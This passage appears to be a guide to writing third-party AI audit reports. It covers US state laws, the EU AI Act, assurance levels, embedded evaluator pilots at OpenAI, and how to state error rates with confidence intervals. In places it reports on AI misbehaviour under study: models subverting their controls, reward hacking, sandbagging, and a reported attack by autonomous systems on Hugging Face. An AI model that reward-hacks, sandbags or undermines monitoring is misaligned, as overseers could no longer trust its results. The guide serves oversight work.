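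The auditors check compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Section 10 also requires the developer to publish a report with each new model and to send the state its summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The text limits the audit to Section 10, although the law firm Cooley describes it as covering compliance with the whole Act. An auditor therefore need not examine the duty to report serious incidents or the protections for whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

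The audit report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied";
- any "material deviations", with an explanation of each and its rationale, and any recommendations for improving compliance;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority;
- the names of the people involved in the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, and the procedures for managing such conflicts;
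- the method, and the nature of the information the auditors reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

"Deviation" here means the developer's departure from the law, which is a system deviation. The Act doesn't require auditors to disclose departures from their own plan. They should do so anyway under the heading of method, because a reader can't judge a finding that the developer "substantially complied" without knowing what the auditors skipped.

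The Illinois General Assembly did not define "substantially complied" or "material". If a developer releases four models in a year and publishes the required report on one of them three weeks late, one auditor could call this substantial compliance and not mention it further, while another could record a material deviation. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these barely exist for the safety of frontier models. ISAE 3000 would at least require auditors to settle their criteria before starting and to state a level of assurance, which the Act does not require. Auditors who don't use ISAE 3000 should define both terms in the report.

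A more serious weakness is that the developer writes much of the standard it is audited against. Section 10 lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, but the developer chooses the thresholds. An auditor can find that a company kept to its threshold but has no clear mandate to say that the threshold is too high. The penalties also give the developer a reason to promise little, because it can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework and up to $3 million for each later violation. The main counterweight is that the framework is public, so a company that promises much less than its competitors will probably be criticized.

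Auditors may see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, and whatever else they reasonably need. But the developer may require them to read this material on its premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies. The developer may pay the auditors, but the payment may not depend on the audit's result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

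The developer has 30 days after the auditors deliver their report to post a short summary of the findings and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The Act allows redactions for trade secrets, security and a few other reasons, and the developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. State officials who ask for access to the report are entitled only to a redacted version. This is weaker than the European rule, because an official who suspects that a redaction hides a bad finding cannot simply read the original text.

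Cooley warns its clients that an audit report could guide regulators and serve as evidence in lawsuits. The warning is probably right, and it suggests that auditors will face pressure to describe deviations as mildly as they can. An undefined word like "material" gives them wide discretion to do so.

### What California and Virginia enacted

California passed two laws on 9 September 2026, and neither requires any company to undergo an audit. SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations", auditors whom the state designates as expert in assessing AI risks. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must, by 1 January 2028, set the application requirements, the designation criteria and the procedures for suspending or removing an organisation. A designated organisation must report each year to the agency and the legislature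 on its methods and on changes to its governance or funding. These reports need not contain any findings about an AI system.

An earlier draft of SB 813 would have required courts, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, to presume that the developer had taken reasonable care if the system was certified at the time (bill history in CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it. This limit seems wise while nobody knows how good these audits will be.

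AB 1405 does prescribe a report. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Such an audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. The report must include:

- the scope and objectives;
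- the results, and the documentation needed to show their basis;
- for each deficiency, measures that would reasonably address it, where appropriate;
- whether the auditee follows its own safety standards and protocols, as far as they are within the scope;
- the limitations, including anything within the scope that the auditors did not assess and any material gaps in their evidence or access;
- a signed and dated statement that they followed the law.

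The item on limitations is better than anything in the Illinois list, because it makes auditors disclose what they did not examine. The item on deficiencies could be a problem for certification firms, whose own rules forbid them to recommend specific solutions, though the phrase "where appropriate" probably lets them omit such recommendations. Licensed accountants count as meeting the whole list if they follow their professional standards and the report covers the required subject matter.

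The law sets no scale of opinions and requires no particular level of assurance. It leaves the choice of method to "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist. The auditor gives the report to the auditee and keeps the supporting documents for ten years. Nobody has to publish the report or send it to the state. If the benefits agency were in California and hired a firm to check whether its chatbot's controls satisfied state privacy law, the audit would be covered and the report would need all six items. A test of the 5% limit alone probably would not be covered, because the limit is the agency's own rule. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, therefore describes AB 1405 too broadly as a ban on unregistered AI auditing in general.

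Virginia's HB 797 orders only a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs a legislative commission to evaluate whether a framework for independent verification organisations is feasible and what it would cost. If the commission favours one, it must also consider licensing. Its report was due on 1 November 2026. The law does not create a licence, require anyone to be audited or require a report on any AI system.

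Illinois's first audits and California's deadline for designation criteria both fall in 2028 or later, so under these laws 2027 will more likely be spent on drafting than on audits. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, however, predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", the news service MLex (2026) reported in September 2026.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

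The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk AI system goes on the market. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and access to public benefits, the provider (usually the company that developed the system) carries out the assessment itself. It checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, without an independent auditor.

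The result is an EU declaration of conformity, in which the provider identifies the system, declares on its own responsibility that the system meets the requirements, and lists the standards it relied on. The declaration doesn't have to contain test results, error rates or findings, which belong in the technical documentation. The provider must keep that documentation for ten years and show it to national authorities on request. For most of the listed uses, the provider must also put a copy of the declaration in a public EU database, with a short description of the system and its purpose. The public can therefore learn that a company considers its system compliant, but not how well the system performed.

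Providers of certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition, must use an outside assessor, called a notified body, if they have not fully applied the EU's harmonised standards. AI built into products like medical devices follows the assessment procedure for those products, which often involves a notified body. Under the AI Act's own procedure, the notified body examines the documentation and issues a certificate if the system passes. It then audits the provider's quality management periodically and sends each audit report to the provider, but not to the public.

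The version of the Act that the EU adopted in 2024 applies these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. An auditor should check the current consolidated text and state in the report which version of the Act applied on the day of the audit, because a missing declaration is a finding only if the duty was already in force.

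The benefits assistant would be a borderline case in Europe. The Act's list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. A chatbot that only explains the rules is arguably not one of them, but one that tells a claimant she doesn't qualify comes close to evaluating eligibility. If the assistant did count, its provider could do the assessment itself, and no outsider would have to test the assistant in Spanish.

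## Stating scope, access, independence and level of assurance

Nearly all of these laws and standards require auditors to state a scope, but they leave most of the wording to them. The wording matters because a reader who sees only a verdict will probably apply it to the whole system. The report should therefore open with what the conclusion covers, what the auditors could and could not see, who they are and who paid them, and how much confidence their work justifies.

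Brundage and colleagues propose a standard structure for audit reports. The auditors state the scope, including what they left out and why, and the level of assurance. They then give their conclusions, the reasoning behind them, recommendations and supporting documentation. The reasoning should be a separate part of the report because outsiders often can't see confidential evidence and can check only the argument.

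Auditors rarely set the scope alone. Brundage and colleagues note that AI developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public seldom sees. Developers can also strongly influence what outsiders assess and when. Auditors should report who set the scope and whether they asked for a wider one.

### Choosing what the conclusion covers

A scope statement identifies the system, its version, the period covered, the questions the auditors tried to answer, and what the audit excluded. Auditors can frame the questions in different ways. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes the company's work with independent laboratories as open-ended testing, in which outside teams apply their own methods to an area of risk and reach their own assessment. For GPT-5, the areas included offensive hacking, deception and planning laboratory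 experiments. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, proposes instead that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims.

A report is easier to judge when the auditors test specific claims, because readers can compare each claim with the evidence. But if the developer chooses the claims, it can leave out the awkward ones. Auditors who checked only a specific claim such as the benefits assistant's 5% limit would have no reason to report that the assistant asks claimants for their bank details. Open-ended testing can turn up problems nobody made a claim about, though a report of no problems is hard to interpret unless the auditors say where they looked.

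An audit report should also state which stage of development the audit covered. Outside testers have often examined only the final checkpoint, the saved copy of a model that the developer is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the recent attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company is using a model internally, and many depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo Research would benefit from wider access for evaluators, but its argument still seems right. A report on a final checkpoint should say that it does not cover earlier development or internal use before release.

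### Reasonable and limited assurance

ISAE 3000 defines two levels of assurance that accountants can offer. For reasonable assurance, practitioners gather enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. They then state a positive conclusion, for example that in their opinion an agency's published error rates are correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, they do less work and accept more risk, although the result must still add meaningfully to readers' confidence. They state only that nothing has come to their attention that makes them believe the error rates are materially wrong, and they must warn readers in the report that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

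Readers can easily mistake the negative wording for a statement that the system has no problems. An accountant who had only interviewed two managers and read the agency's own statistics could truthfully write that nothing had come to light, even if one in five Spanish answers was wrong. Readers need to know how thoroughly the accountant looked to judge that statement, so the summary of work matters even more in a limited assurance report than in a reasonable assurance one.

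Neither level of assurance corresponds to a percentage. A 95% confidence interval describes the uncertainty from testing only a sample of questions. It doesn't cover the chance that the graders misunderstood the benefit rules or that the agency supplied an unusually good version of the system for the test. Auditors who write "95% assurance" are confusing assurance with statistical confidence.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

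Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, whose general-purpose models are at most a year behind the best. As the level rises from AAL-1 to AAL-4, auditors take less on trust and examine more of the company.

At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI. They want the leading companies to soon reach AAL-2, which requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out material deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

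Relevant access could include the model's internal workings, records of training and of the company's use of computing power, minutes of decisions, and interviews with staff. Where material is too sensitive to hand over, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company show it on site to a few members of the audit team under a strict confidentiality agreement, or have an AI system summarise it. Auditors would then also have to trust the summary, and they should disclose that they used one.

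AALs and the accountants' levels cannot be converted into each other. An accountant's level describes how strongly the evidence supports one conclusion, which may be narrow. An AAL combines the strength of the evidence with the breadth of the audit and the auditors' dependence on the company. If auditors put a large sample of questions to the benefits assistant and grade the answers carefully, they might have grounds for reasonable assurance on its error rates. The audit as a whole might still be closer to AAL-1, because they examined one system and relied on the agency's statements for much of the rest.

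The two scales also treat deception differently. Accountants must stay sceptical, but an audit done in good faith can still miss a skilful forgery. AAL-4 would give more assurance against deception than accountants do, which helps explain why nobody can provide it yet. For now, the most useful thing to borrow from the AAL scale is a plain list of what the auditors took on trust.

### What audit cards add

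An audit card is a structured account of an evaluation's context, by analogy with a model card. It can be a separate document or part of an existing report. Staufer and colleagues, whose scores for twenty published reports appeared earlier, proposed it in April 2025. To decide what it should contain, they scored how strongly each of 25 papers on AI audits and evaluation recommended reporting a given item. They also used structured interviews with experts to refine the template, and they report the views of ten. The template has six headings. In the table below, the third column counts the papers that recommended each heading, at least as a minor argument, and the last column gives the average score of the twenty reports, out of 2.

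| Heading | What auditors disclose | Papers recommending it, of 25 | Average score of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | Expertise and track record | 18 | 0.75 |
| What they evaluate | Scope, goal, type of evaluation, and when the result goes out of date | 20 | 1.25 |
| How they evaluate it | Procedure, and how to interpret the scores | 19 | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | What they could see of the system; computing power, time and funding | 12 | 0.35 |
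| Integrity | Who selected them, who paid them, and their incentives | 11 | 0.15 |
| Review and communication | Independent review, contact details, a way to correct errors | 17 | 1.10 |

The two lowest-scoring headings, access and integrity, are also the ones that the fewest papers recommended. Half the literature did not recommend including them, so writers are not entirely to blame for leaving them out.

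Staufer and colleagues also ask auditors to state their justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout. Stating assumptions was a central argument in 23 of the 25 papers, but only 12 of the 20 reports acknowledged any. Eighteen reports acknowledged limitations, but mostly in general terms. OpenAI's o1 system card discussed the limits of what the company had tested but not those of its procedures. Twelve reports gave some information about the auditors' expertise, and only three about their background.

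Reporting practice also varied within a single company. Four Google DeepMind documents, in order of publication, averaged 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44 across all the items.

Staufer and colleagues also looked at 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary norms and developers' own safety policies. Most lacked guidance on rigorous reporting, so it is possible to satisfy a framework that requires an evaluation without telling readers what the evaluators could not see.

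Under this scoring, a report gets full marks for review if it states that nobody reviewed the work and explains why. Auditors should likewise fill in every heading, even if only with "none" and a reason.

### Independence and AEF-1

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers some of the same topics for outside evaluators: who they are, the limits on their access and the constraints on what they may publish. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has its own practices for outside assessment, but its members are the companies that auditors would be assessing.

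*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the non-profit laboratory Transluce on 13 November 2026, is an example of such disclosure. Transluce plans for its staff to spend six weeks inside OpenAI from early December, reviewing the company's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it. According to Transluce, its staff may see a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, and the raw text of the models' reasoning, as well as selected evaluations, many transcripts, and documents setting out OpenAI's safety arguments. Transluce says this is not "employee-like" access. The final report will document the conditions of the work using AEF-1.

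Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce promises to publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected the conclusions. This record is more useful than saying only that "access was limited", because readers can see which conclusions each refusal weakens. The agreement also forbids Transluce to publish results about internal-only models, so the public report will leave out some of what its staff learn.

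An auditor's independence depends on more than who pays it. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, provides the equipment and must approve the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are reasonable, but a company could also use them to keep out a harsh critic, so a report should mention any candidate the company rejected.

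Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is also part of OpenAI's programme. OpenAI says Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire should disclose the approach in its own reports, even though declining it may well be a sign of independence.

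### Apollo Research and OpenAI

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo Research were to work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They would investigate subversion, meaning a model's covert attempts to undermine the methods that keep it under control. OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, gave them four claims to assess:

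- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

OpenAI divided the work into two stages. For the first, it promised access to selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged, and researchers who could explain the context.

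In early December, Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo Research, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, head of research at OpenAI, replied that Meinke had misdescribed the access OpenAI planned to give at first. Chen added that he was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making" while talks were continuing. Both statements appear in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

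OpenAI has a fair point about timing. It had announced two stages and promised only "selected" material for the first, so Apollo Research may have been judging only the initial offer of access. In a statement to NPR, reported in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the company said that no standards exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo Research had already said that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

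Apollo Research has the better argument if Meinke's description is accurate. Data from one part of one model's training could support only a fraction of the claim about training incentives, and could hardly show whether models had attempted subversion during internal use. The announced first stage included monitoring systems and flagged behaviour, so the access Meinke describes would be narrower than even that modest promise. In the quoted reply, Chen disputes the description but does not say what access was intended. Nightingale, a non-profit safety group outside the agreement, wrote in a memo that the access "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". The talks were still going on as of 5 December.

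If the access stays that narrow and the evaluators find nothing wrong, the statement "Apollo Research found no evidence that OpenAI's models subvert their controls" would be true, but most readers would take it as reassurance about all of OpenAI's models. An honest version would name the model and the part of training, say that the evaluators found no evidence there, and list the claims they could not assess. The pilot's terms allow Apollo Research to publish the questions it could not assess and explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

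A narrow scope does no harm if the conclusion is equally narrow. OpenAI limited the first phase of METR's alignment assessment to a single training run, the company's largest so far using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR's question was about misbehaviour in that run, and METR was to set its own priorities within it. Someone could criticise the choice of run and still accept that the evidence fits the question.

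Auditors' access to staff can also be restricted. Under the pilot's rules, Apollo Research's evaluators can ask to speak to OpenAI employees whom the company has not approved in advance, but must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with them, according to an NPR story carried by MPR News. The evaluators may publish what they learn from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, they can say so. A report that mentions "staff interviews" should therefore state who chose the staff and whether the auditors could use what they heard.

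### Fixed or flexible templates

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) proposed a template and tried it out. The template borrows from assurance reports in accounting and includes recommendations for improving the system. It comes with a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for everyone from leaders to affected communities, and a rubric for rating each stage of a system's life. They use "assurance" to mean the whole constructive process of examining a system, while accountants use it to mean the confidence that results, so auditors who borrow from both should define the word.

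The team tried the framework on a tool that tags business documents in a large private firm and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. It worked in both settings and revealed problems specific to each system. The team then interviewed six experienced practitioners. The trials and interviews showed that assurance needs to be flexible and that its timing matters.

This evidence is encouraging but early, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The people who designed the framework also ran the trials, and they had no comparison group. We can't tell from two cases whether a competent auditor would have found the same problems without the framework. Kim and colleagues concede that one-off audits may find similar issues, but argue that those audits lack consistency and don't allow systems to be compared.

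The best argument for a fixed template is that it makes reports comparable. Staufer and colleagues could discover that reports neglect access only by checking every report against the same headings. Fixed headings also make omissions easy to see, because an auditor who must include a section on payment has to either write something in it or leave it blank.

A fixed template can also make auditors spend effort on the wrong questions. Computing power matters greatly when they test the most a frontier model can do, but hardly matters for a benefits chatbot. The chatbot's auditors need space to define a wrong answer, which a frontier template might lack. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a checkbox exercise, and templates make that easy. In 2026, the international network of government AI institutes left open whether templates should be fixed or flexible.

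The best compromise is probably to fix the headings and let auditors decide what to write under them. Brundage and colleagues want something similar, with a standard structure for reports but freedom for auditors to choose methods and adjust the scope as issues emerge. Audit cards also leave the details of method to the guidance for each kind of evaluation. But headings alone aren't enough, because an auditor could write "selected models and relevant data" under "access" and tell readers almost nothing. The template should require a list of access requests, with the answer to each and its effect on the conclusions, because someone can check that list and find it wrong.

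### A scope statement for the benefits assistant

The auditors of the benefits assistant could open their report like this:

> The auditors examined release 4.1 of the benefits assistant, as it ran on the agency's public website from 5 to 16 October 2026. They tested whether more than 5% of its answers were wrong in English, and whether more than 5% were wrong in Spanish. An appendix defines a wrong answer and explains how the auditors chose the questions. The agency proposed this scope and the auditors accepted it. They did not examine other languages, because the agency offers the assistant only in these two, or officials' decisions on claims, because the assistant plays no part in them. The agency chose the auditors by public tender and pays them a fixed fee regardless of the result. No member of the team has worked for the agency or the language model's supplier. The agency may remove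 personal data from the published report but may not change the findings. It gave the auditors the assistant's instructions, the documents the assistant draws on and a log of changes. The auditors relied on the agency's statement that the log is complete. On 7 October they asked the supplier for records of the Spanish text it had used to train the model. The supplier refused on 9 October, citing trade secrets. The refusal does not affect the error rates, which the auditors calculated from the assistant's answers, but it prevents them from confirming or ruling out the training data as a cause of errors in Spanish. The auditors followed ISAE 3000 (Revised), in its 2022 text, and adapted it because they took the measurements themselves. They give reasonable assurance on whether each error rate was within the limit for this release and period. They give no assurance on later releases or on the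 agency's procedures.

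## Summarising test results

"The assistant answered 97% of English questions correctly" could describe many different tests. Readers need to know which release the auditors tested, whether they typed the questions into the public website or sent them to the bare language model, who marked the answers, and how questions that got no reply were counted.

Even the name of a test can mislead. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, to results from the company Artificial Analysis. The figure is the model's accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, a smaller version of the test. Anyone who compared it with another model's score on the whole of MATH would be comparing results from two different tests.

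### What has to accompany a score

The report should give the exact release and test dates from the scope statement and name the company that ran the underlying model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) warns that different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Some limit how much text the model can take in at once, and some store its numbers at lower precision, which saves money. The Network, in which nine countries and the European Union cooperate on testing AI, also wants evaluators to record the settings and the version of the test code.

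The harness can affect a test result as much as the model does. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness preserved the relevant context. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in similar exercises from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest budget. A report on such a test should state the attempts, tokens, time and money allowed, and present the score as a result for that budget rather than the most the model can do.

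How hard the auditors should try to improve a model's test performance depends on what they want to know. To find out whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, they should get the best performance they can from it. The auditors of the benefits assistant should test it with the agency's instructions unchanged, because residents get whatever the assistant produces by default.

Auditors who improve the prompts should use one set of questions to do so and another for the final score. The International Network describes using the same questions for both as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work. As a starting point, it suggests setting aside two to five questions for exploring, then using 70–80% of the rest for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the reported result.

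People can mark the answers, or another AI model can. The International Network recommends checking an AI grader against human judgements on a representative sample, and the report should give the error rates this check reveals. Small ones matter a lot when the system itself rarely fails. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of correct answers and misses 10% of wrong ones, an assistant with a true error rate of 3% will seem to have a rate of 0.97 × 2% + 0.03 × 90% = 4.6%. Auditors who know both of the grader's error rates can correct for them:

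true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

In this case, the corrected figure is (4.64% − 2%) ÷ (1 − 0.02 − 0.10) = 3%. It is less certain than it looks, because the grader's error rates are estimates too. The auditors also need to check the grader separately in each language. Otherwise, a grader with poor Spanish could make the assistant appear to perform differently across languages when it doesn't.

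Excluding results can turn a failure into a pass. If the auditors had sent 620 English questions, received 20 empty replies and left those out, 18 wrong answers among the other 600 would give an error rate of 3.0%. Counting the empty replies as wrong would give 38 ÷ 620 = 6.1%. Either choice could be right, depending on whether the assistant or the harness failed. In both cases, the report should give the number of exclusions and the reason for them, and preferably both rates.

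OpenAI cites a larger adjustment by METR, which tests frontier models. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could, at a set level of reliability, complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, and discounting those cut the estimate to about 6 hours. A reader who saw only the second figure would not know how much the estimate depended on the reviewers' judgement.

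Finally, the auditors should fix the pass mark, and the rule for applying it, before they see any results. The International Network considers this kind of preregistration best practice, and recommends that evaluators draft the results report before they start work on the model. The agency has already set a limit of 5% wrong answers, but the auditors still have to decide what to conclude if the data don't show whether the true rate is above or below it. A sensible rule is that the assistant meets the limit if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below 5%, exceeds it if the whole interval lies above 5%, and otherwise has an inconclusive result.

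### Where the guidance differs

The broadest guidance, AI 800-2 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is still a draft. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The announcements that NIST's AI centre listed in early December 2026 include no final version, so auditors who cite AI 800-2 should call it an initial public draft and give its date.

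The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the third part asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for each question as well as totals, and qualify their claims. It lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

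The International Network builds on the NIST draft and gives outside evaluators more detail on elicitation. But it doesn't explain how to interpret results, and it covers only tests that a computer grades. For agents, which take actions over many steps, it mostly refers readers to other documents.

OpenAI starts from the claim a test is meant to support. An evaluation may estimate what a model can do, test how well safeguards resist attack, or compare models under equal conditions, and OpenAI recommends a different harness for each purpose. It also wants reports to explain how the evaluators looked for things that could distort the score:

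- reward hacking;
- refusals that hide what the model can do;
- contamination, where the model has seen the answers in training or can look them up;
- faulty test questions;
- sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

This is the best available guidance on harnesses and budgets, but OpenAI's closing list of details to report includes neither a confidence interval nor the grader's error rate. OpenAI also has an interest in how outsiders test its models, and it asks those evaluating capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding product. Its advice to try hard to elicit capabilities still seems credible, because doing so tends to make OpenAI's own models look more dangerous. Its warning that too large a budget can exaggerate a weakness in safeguards deserves more caution.

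STREAM is a standard that researchers proposed in 2025 for developers' reports on their own models. It started with tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It also covers how the results inform the developer's decisions, something outside auditors often can't know. Reuel and colleagues class it as covering only part of what an evaluation report needs.

None of the four was written for a benefits chatbot, but the auditors could follow the International Network on record-keeping, NIST on statistics and OpenAI on checks for distorted scores. For answers that people grade, they could also consult ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post whose principles apply beyond automated tests.

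### How much published results leave out

Reuel and colleagues built a tool that collects published evaluation results and checks what was reported with them. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks (standard tests) and 101,843 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the reports left out at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the prompt format or the randomness setting. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same thing, the outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings and the developers gave none.

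The benchmarks were no better documented. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information that Reuel and colleagues look for. Some of the missing information may have been published, because the tool gathers its data automatically from existing collections and could miss a setting that a developer mentioned only in a PDF. However, this is unlikely to explain most of such a large gap.

The tool also shows that scores are rarely checked by a second party. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Of the groups of results that came from several organisations, 51.9% contained results that differed by more than the 5% threshold set by Reuel and colleagues. People may be more likely to repeat a test when they doubt the first result, so the other scores may not be this unstable. Still, an auditor who relies on a developer's published score should try to reproduce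 at least part of it.

Academic papers also often test old or weak models and then draw conclusions about AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026 and identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. They used a capability index from the research group Epoch AI to compare the tested models with the best one available to the public at the time. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, which is about a third larger than the 7.9-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

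This figure depends partly on guesses about when the tests took place, because only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor examined gave a date. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was smaller, at 3.52 points. That figure is more trustworthy for those papers, though researchers who report dates may also choose models more carefully. Testing a model behind the frontier doesn't make a result wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so they can't tell how many conclusions a newer model would overturn.

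Gringras and Salahshoor's findings on disclosure don't depend on the index. Among full-text papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether the researchers had switched reasoning on. They also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" rather than about the models tested, and they propose a 13-item checklist to fix this. An audit summary can go wrong in the same way if it says "AI can't explain benefits in Spanish" when the audit found only that release 4.1 gave wrong answers to 9% of Spanish questions in October 2026.

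### Calculating the error rates

The auditors graded 600 English answers from the benefits assistant and found 18 wrong, an error rate of 3.0%. Of 400 Spanish answers, 36 were wrong, a rate of 9.0%. Other questions would have given slightly different rates, so the report should include an interval around each.

The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, suits error rates close to zero. If p is the observed error rate and n the number of answers, its two ends are

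[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If auditors drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

For English, p is 0.03 and n is 600. The middle of the interval is (0.03 + 0.0032) ÷ 1.0064 = 0.0330, and the distance from there to each end is 1.96 × √(0.0000485 + 0.0000027) ÷ 1.0064 = 0.0139. The interval therefore runs from 1.9% to 4.7%. The same calculation gives the other rows:

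| Answers | Number | Wrong | Error rate | 95% interval | Against the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 600 | 18 | 3.0% | 1.9–4.7% | Within it |
| Spanish | 400 | 36 | 9.0% | 6.6–12.2% | Above it |
| Both together | 1,000 | 54 | 5.4% | 4.2–7.0% | Inconclusive |

The pooled interval includes 5%, so the last row alone does not show whether the assistant meets the limit. The separate rows do, although each is based on fewer answers. The pooled result is inconclusive because it averages a rate well below the limit with one well above it.

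Auditors could even produce a pass by changing the mix of questions. With 900 English questions, 100 Spanish ones and the same error rates, they would count 27 + 9 = 36 errors in 1,000 answers. The pooled error rate would be 3.6%, with an interval of 2.6% to 4.9%, so the assistant would seem to meet the limit despite getting 9% of Spanish answers wrong. The agency's rule applies to each language, so the pooled rate shouldn't determine whether the assistant passes. If the auditors report it at all, it should come after the separate English and Spanish rates.

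The English result is closer to the 5% limit than it looks. If the graders missed two wrong answers, there would be 20 errors instead of 18, the interval would reach 5.1%, and the result would be inconclusive. The Spanish finding is more secure, because the interval would still lie above 5% even if seven of the 36 answers marked wrong were actually right. Readers can't work this out from the percentages alone, which is a good reason to print the counts.

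Splitting the results further soon stops being useful. If 40 of the Spanish questions concerned one small benefit and the assistant got three of them wrong, the error rate would be 7.5%, with an interval from 2.6% to 19.9%. The auditors could report this result as a reason to test more, but not as a finding that the assistant exceeds the limit for that benefit.

In the report, the summary could read:

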